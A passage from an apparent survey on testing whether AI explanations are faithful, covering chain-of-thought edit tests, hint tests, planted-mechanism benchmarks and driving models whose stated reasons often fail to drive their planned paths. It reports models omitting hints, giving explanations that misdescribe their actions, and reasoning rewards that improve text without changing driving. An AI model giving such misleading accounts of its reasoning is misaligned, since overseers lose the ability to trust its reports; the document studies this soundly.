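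- φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The number of sets doubles with each extra word, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample. The measure then takes three steps:

1. Divide each word's value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives the word's share of the total.
2. Do this for the answer and for each word of the explanation, and average the shares over the explanation.
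3. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares. A score of 1 means that the same words contributed in the same proportions.

The invented systems A and B, which give the same answers and explanations, would get different scores. Only A's classifier reads the premise, so only A's answer can depend on the word "stick". With invented shares for three words of the stick pair, the scores are:

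| | "stick" | "empty-handed" | "walking" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (both systems) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| A's answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| B's answer | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

CC-SHAP needs no specially written edits, but it doesn't check what the explanation claims about the words. It works by hiding words and observing the output, so it doesn't really look inside the model either. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this and class CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency.

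### Different tests on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and up to seven older tests per task on 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI examples that passed each older test for three of the models.

| Test | LLaMA 2-7B | Mistral-7B (chat) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 65 | 60 | 58 |
| Planted hint | 1 | 47 | 100 |
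| Chain cut short | 53 | 32 | 0 |
| Chain replaced by filler | 57 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistake added to the chain | 58 | 26 | 0 |
| Chain paraphrased | 47 | 59 | 100 |

LLaMA 2-7B looks almost wholly unfaithful on the hint test but better than Mistral on four of the others. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, almost never changed its answer when the testers planted a hint or edited its chain of thought. Regardless of the content of its explanations, it therefore scored 100% on the hint and paraphrase tests, where an unchanged answer counts as a pass, and 0% on the three tests whose edits should change the answer.

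Such disagreement does not prove that any of the tests is wrong, since a text can report a cause without being one, or be a cause without reporting it. The three edits that should change the answer agree fairly well for LLaMA 2-7B (53, 57 and 58), given a margin of error of about ten points. But readers who know only that the tests are called "faithfulness" tests would draw opposite conclusions about the same model from different tests.

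### What behaviour can establish

The objection applies more to passes than to failures. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders of two job applicants and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5's preference reversed. Gender therefore affected the choice, whatever happened inside the model, and an explanation that didn't mention gender omitted a cause. A pass is weaker evidence because a shortcut might happen to give the same answer as the stated reasons.

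*Breaking the Chain* (2026) measures this difference. A model writes an intermediate structure from which a fixed rule computes the answer. The weaker score is how often the model's answer follows from its own structure. The stronger score also requires the answer to follow from the structure after the researchers alter it. A model that relies on a shortcut will usually fail this second test. Both scores use only the model's outputs, but the stronger one gives evidence about what causes the answer.

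*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, treats the faithfulness of a chain of thought as one kind of self-consistency. The tester changes a factor described as decisive in the chain and checks whether the new answer fits the stated reason. An overseer often wants to know whether a model's stated reasons predict its behaviour. Someone who uses a model to screen applicants, for example, needs to predict how it will treat the next one, and if the model is closed, that person can check only its behaviour. The test can miss inconsistencies, because a model may behave consistently on every tested input and differently when a rare trigger appears, a possibility Parcalabescu and Frank also raise.

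Researchers who have a model's parameters can make the change inside the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, train a model to forget the information in one step of its chain and check whether its answer changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds internal features that are active both in the chain and when the model answers, removes them, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Both methods still measure the effect on the output, but they show that the answer depends on something inside the model linked to the stated reasoning.

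These internal tests may capture something more general. The evidence comes from *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the thesis result on training. Training a model to do well on one kind of chain edit improved its score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on tests that don't change the parameters in 47 of 55 comparisons. The second result is more consistent, but it doesn't establish that any of these tests identifies faithful explanations.

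### Planting the reason in advance

To check a test, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. They can get these from a model with a planted mechanism, which is a decision rule that someone deliberately trained or built into it.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used this approach to check highlighting methods in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted made-up words, #0 and #1, into copies of film reviews and other texts. In the simplest version, a single inserted word determined the label, while in another the label depended on the order of two inserted words. They then trained models on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts.

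They also confirmed that the models had learnt the rule. On new altered texts, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without the planted words were right half the time. The planted words must therefore have driven the answers, and a good method should rank them first. The score is the share of top-ranked words that belong to the planted rule, counting one word for the first rule and two for the second. On short film reviews, the results were:

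| Network | Highlighting method | One planted word | Order of two planted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| | LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| LSTM (an older design) | Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| | LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient length is the size of each word's gradient, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector. The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM when order mattered. So a method that finds one planted word can fail on a slightly harder rule or a different network. Real shortcuts may be even harder to find.

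Free-text explanations need another design, because the tester must have whole sentences that are true or false of the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, a copy that has Berlin as the capital should answer "no", and so should a copy that has London. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then a true account of the first copy and a false account of the second. Zaman and Srivastava ran each test on one copy with both explanations and calculated:

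- D = (pairs in which the true explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

A test that gives graded scores at random would get a D of 0.5. The table shows the results for explanations written before the answer, on three tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The multi-step task had only 200 examples.

| Test | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step: Qwen | Multi-step: Gemma |
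|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain cut short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Added mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

No test beat chance on every task with both models, and none did significantly better than chance on the multi-step task. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, but even at its best here, it ranked the false explanation at least as high as the true one 39% of the time. Replacing the chain with filler picked out the true explanation in 82% of the factual pairs with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma, so checking that test on Qwen alone would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

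The word-insertion test scored 0.000 throughout, and a simulatability test never scored above 0.077. Both tests grade so coarsely that the two explanations usually tie, and D counts a tie as a failure, so the low scores don't make them worse than guessing. If a tie counted as half a success, a test that always tied would score 0.5. Counting ties as failures also inflates the advantage that Zaman and Srivastava report for graded scores over pass-or-fail versions of the same tests.

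The low scores may also reflect faults in the planted mechanisms. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false fact in the prompt, so the original fact remained in the model's parameters and could still affect the answer. They checked the edits by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the true explanation than to the false one. It nearly always did on the factual task, but less than half the time on a fourth task about analogies. The results on that task, which the table leaves out, are therefore weak evidence about the tests. Changing the parameters instead of the prompt gave lower scores overall.

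A newer benchmark, BonaFide, avoids editing the model. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed to reach it. In a hypothetical puzzle that can be solved only by decoding a fresh random key, a model that solves it must have decoded the key, so a chain that describes a different method is unfaithful. BonaFide has 3,066 labelled chains from 13 tasks and 10 models.

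Most tests performed close to chance and did worse on longer chains. The best test for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, so it would rank a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70% of the time. A different test did best on single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither test worked well in both settings, and both needed a lot of computation. The reasons are known only for tasks built this way, but a test that fails on these tasks deserves little trust on others.

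Another option is to judge the tests against human labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) does this with 1,304 chains from FaithCoT-Bench and reports that automatic tests fail to detect unfaithful chains when the model's answer is wrong. But experts assigned those labels by reading the chains, so when a label and a test disagree, either could be wrong.

### When a chain leaves out a hint

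Better knowledge of models' reasons would also help with a dispute about the hint test. In their later paper, Zaman and Srivastava argued that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To support this, they separated two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given question x and chain c. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, and cₕ a chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it:

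- Direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- Indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The second line removes the hint from the question and keeps only the chain that the hint produced. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the chain, which was not just a justification written afterwards. When the hint was in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, so more of the hint's influence bypassed the chain.

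Their other main evidence is that models mention the hint more often when they get more attempts. The figure of up to 90% from the last section is the chance that at least one of several sampled chains mentions it. If n sampled chains lead to the hinted answer and m of them mention the hint, the chance for k attempts is

- 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. One model, Gemma-3-4B, came close to 90% with 16 attempts and the professor hint, while the other two small models stayed below 50%.

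This evidence helps an overseer less than it seems. If each chain had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 90% of the time, but a person who read only one chain would see no mention 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, the rate would grow with more attempts for every type of hint, whereas it hardly grew for metadata or for black squares that marked the answer. But the rate would also stay flat if the model almost never mentioned those hints. The language model that judged the mentions was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers' other findings held when they limited those tests to chains with no hint words, but they did not recheck the 90% figure this way.

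Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, answer that completeness is part of faithfulness. They require a chain of thought to describe every critical cause of the answer, but not every computation. Their example is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a false hint that these add up to 32. If the model copies the 32 and never mentions the hint, the chain has left out the reason for the error. They grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimate that 21.7% have methods or safety arguments that depend on the chain being faithful.

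The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that chains omit things and recommend using several tests. An omission matters to a reader if the missing fact would have changed the reader's decision. Anyone who knew about the triangle hint would reject the answer of 32, so calling that chain "merely incomplete" understates the problem. If a model adds 36 and 59 partly from memory and partly by calculation but describes only the calculation, the omission is harmless for most purposes. Zaman and Srivastava's evidence shows that omitting a hint does not make the rest of a chain irrelevant to the answer, but it doesn't show that the omission is safe.

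### References taken from the model itself

Bastings and colleagues used the planted words as the reference and scored highlights by how closely they matched it. This was a valid test of faithfulness because the reference recorded what drove the model, which the e-SNLI references do not.

Researchers can obtain such references without planting anything, by experimenting on an ordinary model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They ran each question again without the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. This record became the reference explanation. They then trained models to predict it from the question and the hint, and scored the predictions by exact match:

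| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Exact match with the reference |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the references | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the references | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had worded the hints so that about half the answers changed. Training helped most when a model explained its own answers. This may be partly because Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint more easily than Llama can. Qwen's explanations were still correct about its behaviour, and an overseer could use them to find answers that depended on a hint.

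Exact match is a cruder comparison than BERTScore or an LLM judge, but a match here is evidence about the model because the reference came from an experiment on it. That evidence covers only what the experiment tested. A correct statement about the hint doesn't show whether the model also relied on, say, the length of the options. In addition, the trained copy is explaining the original model, and training may have changed how the copy itself would answer.

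References of this kind can have faults too. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, using descriptions from an automated procedure as references. The trained model's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the references did, with a correlation of 0.451 versus 0.433. As with e-SNLI, a model can lose points for giving a better explanation than the reference.

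Training towards references based on intervention results also avoids rewarding a writer for giving an annotator's reason when the model used a shortcut. The writer instead scores higher for reporting the shortcut, at least where the experiments reveal it.

The builder of system B knows that the classifier never receives the premise, so a reference of this kind might read: "The premise made no difference, and the word 'empty-handed' signalled a contradiction." An LLM judge given this reference would accept the explanation that B relied on "empty-handed", which scored close to zero against the annotators' version, and would reject the explanation about the stick.

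## Driving models: matching the reference and steering the car

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes camera images and produces text and a planned path for the car. The text might read "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk." The path is a list of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds. Benchmarks usually compare the text with a reference explanation and the path with the one a human driver took. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can do well on both comparisons even if its path doesn't depend on its reasoning. A tester can check whether the path depends on the reasoning by editing the text or images and measuring how many metres the path moves.

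### Whose reasons the references give

The oldest driving references are single sentences written by people. BDD-X, from 2018, has about 26,000 of them. In such datasets, a typical explanation for a lane change is that it was safe.

In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) argued that human drivers reason in several steps, so they replaced the single sentence with a graph of linked questions and answers. The questions start with what is in the scene, then cover what each object may do next and which actions would be safe. The last steps are a choice among five speeds and five steering directions, and the path. People and programs produced about 91 question-answer pairs per frame for 4,871 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real streets. Checkers inspected a tenth of each batch and sent the whole batch back if too many answers were bad.

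Another part of DriveLM is made without annotators, using a driving simulator in which a rule-based program called PDM-Lite drives the car. The labelling software reads from the simulator which objects are present and which of PDM-Lite's rules fired, then puts these into sentence templates. If the rule about stop signs made PDM-Lite brake, a reference can give the stop sign as the reason. That explanation is faithful to PDM-Lite but may be false for a model that learns to copy it, because the model might brake at the same spot only because the car ahead did.

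Nvidia's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier references on other grounds. Some recommend only caution, and some cite scenery such as sunny weather that had no effect on the driving. Others cite events that happened after the decision, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. Nvidia's own references, called Chain of Causation, follow a stricter procedure:

1. The annotator watches the two seconds before the driver's decision and marks everything that could have influenced it.
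2. The annotator watches the next six seconds and picks the decision from a fixed list, with at most one entry for speed (such as yielding) and one for steering (such as changing lanes).
3. The annotator writes an explanation that uses only the factors marked in the first step, plus any route instructions or traffic signals.

The annotator should also name the most immediate cause. If the car is second in the queue at a red light, the reference explanation is the stopped car ahead, not the light. This convention is sensible, but a model that reacted to the light would lose points for giving the light as its reason.

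Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the 700,000 Chain of Causation explanations. Nvidia also used GPT-5 to check explanations through true-or-false questions, and GPT-5's verdicts agreed with human verdicts 92% of the time.

Other projects give very different impressions of how well language models do this work. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the human driver's future path and a list of the objects, lights and lanes in the scene, and had it explain about 50,000 driving decisions. Human reviewers rejected only 2 of about 5,000 explanations. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 identify which objects in a scene influenced the car. Reviewers corrected 46% of 3,189 scenes, and nine in ten corrections changed whether an object counted as a cause. Claude's most common mistake was to count a visible but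 irrelevant object as a cause.

The tasks were different, and a scene needed correction if it had a mistake about even one object. But reviewers may also find it easier to accept a fluent explanation of a known path than a separate claim about each object. If so, the low rejection rate for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence that its explanations name the right causes.

### High scores without the camera

Driving benchmarks compare answers with references using word-overlap scores such as BLEU and CIDEr (which gives more weight to rarer phrases) and, increasingly, LLM judges. DriveLM uses both kinds. One of its scores compares the structure of the texts, and the other, called the GPT score, is a number ChatGPT-3.5 gives the model's answer based on the question and the reference. LingoQA, another set of questions about driving scenes, has its own automatic judge.

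Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, examined such scores with DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 question-answer pairs based on DriveLM. They tested 12 models on clean images, images damaged in 15 ways, and completely black images. DriveLM's own model did well on word overlap partly because it had learned the format of the references in training. They gave the GPT judge a detailed rubric, and its scores were less affected by format. The table shows the GPT scores, out of 100, for clean and black images.

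| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 → 36.5 | 51.3 → 49.1 | 75.8 → 73.2 | 45.4 → 50.0 |
| Dolphins (trained for driving) | 9.6 → 11.0 | 32.7 → 40.0 | 52.9 → 61.0 | 8.8 → 11.9 |
| DriveLM's model (trained for driving) | 16.9 → 8.8 | 44.3 → 4.7 | 68.7 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 27.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 30.1 → 17.7 | 49.4 → 5.6 | 61.3 → 53.4 | 51.3 → 39.5 |

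GPT-4o lost almost nothing without images, and Dolphins improved on all four tasks. Xie and colleagues describe this as a general trend, but in the table, DriveLM's model and the large Qwen model lost about nine-tenths of their prediction scores. The problem is clearest on perception questions, where 7 of the 12 models scored higher with black images than with clean ones.

A model can answer without images because the questions contain clues. They often name the camera that captured an object and the object's position in the frame, and the model can use these to guess how the object is moving. Some answers are also far more common than others. In DriveLM, the correct answer to 78.6% of multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour is that it will go straight. Xie and colleagues rebalanced these answers for DriveBench, so the imbalance cannot explain the scores in the table. On open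 questions, general advice such as keeping a safe distance suits nearly any scene.

This experiment resembles the one on e-SNLI in which a classifier chose labels without reading the premise. It shows that an answer can match the reference without any information from the scene, but not that GPT-4o ignores the images when it has them.

The LLM judge also scored generously. On behaviour questions with four options, GPT-4o picked the right one 25.5% of the time with clean images, about as often as guessing would. Its GPT score on these questions was still 45.4, because the judge also gives credit for the explanation. People who answered a sample of the questions were right 69.5% of the time.

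The models rarely mentioned that an image was damaged unless the question brought it up. When the question mentioned the damage, some models replied that they could not tell what an object was doing, and accuracy usually fell. For a simulated camera failure, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 12.9 percentage points. A model therefore loses points on this benchmark for honestly saying it can't see, when a confident guess might have earned them.

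### Training a model to match

Alpamayo-R1, the driving VLA described in the paper of the same name, turns reference matching into a training goal. The model first learns to imitate the Chain of Causation explanations and the human drivers' paths. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, it produces several outputs for the same scene, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

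- **Reasoning.** A language model acts as critic. It receives a camera frame, the reference and the model's explanation, and gives a grade from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the behaviour and its causes fully agree with the reference.
- **Consistency.** A program translates the planned path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour stated in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering agree, and 0 otherwise.
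- **Path quality.** This part rewards paths that are close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky motion.

Nvidia tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Critic's grade | Text and path agree | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
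| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the explanations came much closer to the references but agreed with the model's own path less often than before. This is what we would expect from Christiano and colleagues' argument about human simulators, since the easiest way to earn more of this reward may be to change the text without changing the driving. Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85 without lowering the critic's grade, so a model can learn both to match the references and to agree with its own path, but developers have to reward the two separately.

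The consistency reward checks whether the text matches what the car does, but not whether the stated reason is the real one. Suppose the text says the car is slowing for a pedestrian, but it is actually slowing for a red light. The program counts the text and path as consistent because the car slows in both. If the reference also names the pedestrian, the critic gives the text a high score too, and the model gets full marks for a false explanation.

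Nvidia also has evidence that learning to explain makes a model drive better. It trained one small model on paths alone and another on paths with explanations. Each proposed six paths per scene, and the error of the best one over six seconds was 0.834 m without explanations and 0.794 m with them. The gap was larger on a set of difficult scenes, at 0.994 m without and 0.868 m with. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model trained with explanations left the drivable area 11% of the time, compared with 17% for the model trained without them. This is the best argument here for collecting careful references, but it doesn't show whether the text affects the path. Practice at explaining could improve how a network interprets a scene even if its path doesn't depend on what it writes.

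### Taking the reasoning away

Song and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no benefit. They trained several versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on DriveMind, their dataset of 50,000 explained decisions, leaving certain inputs or the reasoning text out of each version. They scored each version's three-second plans out of 100, both against the recorded drive (open loop) and in a simulator that carried out the plan (closed loop).

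| What the model had | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, and data on the car's motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Reasoning and images, but no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Reasoning and images, but no motion or route data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

A model without camera input or reasoning planned as well as the full model, but removing the motion and route data made planning much worse. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the models plan by extrapolating from the car's current motion.

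If a blind planner can score 92, the test leaves reasoning little room to help, since a car's speed and direction largely determine where it will be over three seconds. The results in *Alpamayo-R1* fit this reading. Explanations reduced that model's error by about 3% over three seconds and 5% over six, and by about 13% over six seconds on difficult scenes. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to, though they also used different models and references.

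Training a model without reasoning shows whether it needs to learn to reason. Testing whether a model that has learnt to reason uses its reasoning requires changing the text while the model is running. Song and colleagues also did this, replacing the driving decision in the full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene before the model planned. The scores hardly changed, at 92.4 and 92.2. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene made just as little difference.

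To see how much the model relied on the motion data, they added a small false sideways speed to it. If the speed v is wrong by a fraction δ to one side, a planner that simply believed the data would end up δ × v × T metres off after T seconds. The measure compares the actual shift with this:

- Relative effect = (distance between the endpoints planned with and without the false speed) / (δ × v × T)

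For a car going 10 metres per second, a δ of 0.1 is a false sideways speed of 1 metre per second, which adds up to 3 metres over three seconds. A model that relied on its cameras would score near zero. A version of the full model with more reinforcement learning scored 2.17, so its plan shifted more than twice the distance calculated from the false speed. GPT-4o, which had no special driving training, scored 1.35.

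The most worrying result came from mirroring the car's past positions, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every case Song and colleagues inspected, the model still used the images to give correct reasons for the original direction, then planned a path in the opposite direction. These explanations would have scored well against the references, but a passenger reading them would have expected the car to turn the other way.

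### Editing the reasoning, with a paraphrase as control

Song and colleagues measured how good the plans were, but a plan can change without getting better or worse. Manalu and colleagues instead measured how far the path moved. They tested four driving VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. Like Lanham and colleagues, they edited the model's own reasoning and let it continue from there. They used five edits:

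- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with dots of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- **Negate:** use a template to reverse the decision, for example by stating that there is no need to stop.

A path may shift a little whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. For each scene, Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, and they subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

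- Effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. To make models comparable, they divided the edit's effect by how far the same model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. Suppose an edit moves the path by 1 metre, a paraphrase by 0.4 metres and blank cameras by 3 metres. The edit's effect is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 metres, or 20% of the effect of blanking.

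Without the paraphrase, the edit would have seemed to have an effect of 33%, part of which was unrelated to meaning. The table shows the measured effects as percentages of the blanking effect. The first two rows use 799 scenes from DriveLM, and the others use 349 events from an Nvidia dataset.

| Model and test set | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
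| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA's path depends much more on having some text in the usual place than on the text's content. Removing the reasoning moved the path more than changing its recommendation did. ORION behaved similarly, which is less surprising because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model, not the written words. Changing ORION's written decision had slightly less effect than paraphrasing it, which is why its number is negative.

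Alpamayo-1.5 is the only one of the four models that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its reasoning had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. This is probably because the images alone are enough for the model to arrive at its usual path, although wrong text can still pull it away from that path. A tester who had only deleted the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it played no part.

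The 14–19% figures look small partly because they are measured against blanking the cameras, an extreme and unnatural input that moves the path a lot. The three edits moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 1.6 to 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could matter in traffic. But an edit that turns "keep going" into "stop" should move it much further, because a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in six seconds if it keeps going and far less if it brakes to a halt. On average, then, the model's path did not come close to following the edited text.

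Chembu and colleagues found even less dependence. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 several contradictory explanations of the same scene, and its path stayed the same each time. But they tested only one scene, so the larger study, which found that explanations have some influence on the path, is better evidence.

Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained only by imitation. The gains from reinforcement learning reported in the Alpamayo-R1 paper don't apply to this version, so its results are not evidence against the consistency reward. Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, which may be why it responds more to meaning. But Nvidia may not have used the published rewards to train it, so the difference between the two models doesn't show that the consistency reward works.

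It is also debatable whether a car should follow an edited text. If the cameras show a pedestrian and the text describes a clear road, a safe car follows the cameras. A low score in the table means that the stated decision had little influence on the path, not that the car drives badly. The text could still accurately describe what the car is about to do and why, but checking this requires other tests.

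### Saying left and going left

The simplest of these compares the model's written reasoning with its planned path, without editing anything. Manalu and colleagues took every scene in which a model's reasoning committed it to going left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended to the left or right of the starting direction.

| Model and test set | Path ended on the stated side | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
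|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models' stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than a coin toss, while AutoVLA's was right about nine times in ten.

The comparison may underrate the Alpamayo models. Their explanations often mention a "nudge", such as moving slightly right to pass a stopped truck. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as brief or temporary, with the car returning to its lane if it crosses a lane line. By the end of the planned path, the car may have moved back, or a bend in the road may have carried it to the other side. A fairer test would measure the car's position within the lane during the manoeuvre. Even so, someone who reads "left" or "right" in these explanations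 learns almost nothing about where the car will be a few seconds later.

AutoVLA's reasoning describes the car's path well, but the content of that reasoning hardly affects the path. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning has some influence on the path but describes its direction poorly. Reasoning can report the cause of an action without being the cause, but AutoVLA has only been shown to report the action correctly, so its stated reason for turning left could still be wrong.

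### Removing what the explanation cites

To test the stated reasons, Manalu and colleagues took the object that each explanation named as important, such as a stopped truck, and used an image-editing model to erase it from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They excluded cases where traces of the object remained or the edit left obvious flaws. They then ran the driving model again on the edited images to get new reasoning and a new path. They prepared 157 such edits for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

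The result for the text was good. In the cases evaluated, the new reasoning no longer treated the erased object as present or important. So these models were not just describing what usually happens on roads, as some of the models in DriveBench could do with black images. When such a model mentions a truck, there probably is one, so its explanations can help readers find out what the system has detected.

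The planned path did not always change when the explanation did. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first explained its path as a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck on the left side of its lane. After Manalu and colleagues erased the truck, the explanation changed to a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. At least one of the two explanations must have misdescribed the path. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and give no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

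Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, did measure a rate, but for simpler decisions and smaller models. They showed videos of accidents, cut off before the collision, to five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and each model had to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep the same speed. They then masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or part of the background, and counted how often the decision changed.

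People changed their decisions mainly when the relevant object was masked. Most models did not show this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases for the relevant object, 45.7% for an irrelevant one and 45.8% for the background. No model changed its decisions even five percentage points more often for the relevant object than for an irrelevant one. A version of the Qwen model with additional reinforcement learning changed its decision more often for the irrelevant object (54.8%) than for the relevant one (48.4%). Since masking a patch of background changed nearly half of the decisions, most of the changes probably reflect general instability and not a response to what was masked.

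Oh and Lee also trained each model to explain what would have prevented the accident and then choose an action. This didn't make the models more selective, but it did change how they drove. On ordinary videos without an accident, the Qwen model wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of clips, up from 25%. So learning to write explanations can greatly change a model's actions without tying them to the causes given in its explanations.

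### Knowing the causes and driving by them

A model might still drive better if it understands which objects matter. CausalDriveBench tests this with 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes. Chembu and colleagues sort the visible objects into three groups. A green light that lets the car proceed is an active cause. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because they would matter if they stepped into the road. A parked car well out of the way is a distractor. The questions cover which objects matter now, what would happen if one of them changed, and what would have happened if it had been different.

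The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of questions correctly, and the best model trained for driving reached 69.3%. Four models scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing, though answers the grading program could not read counted as wrong.

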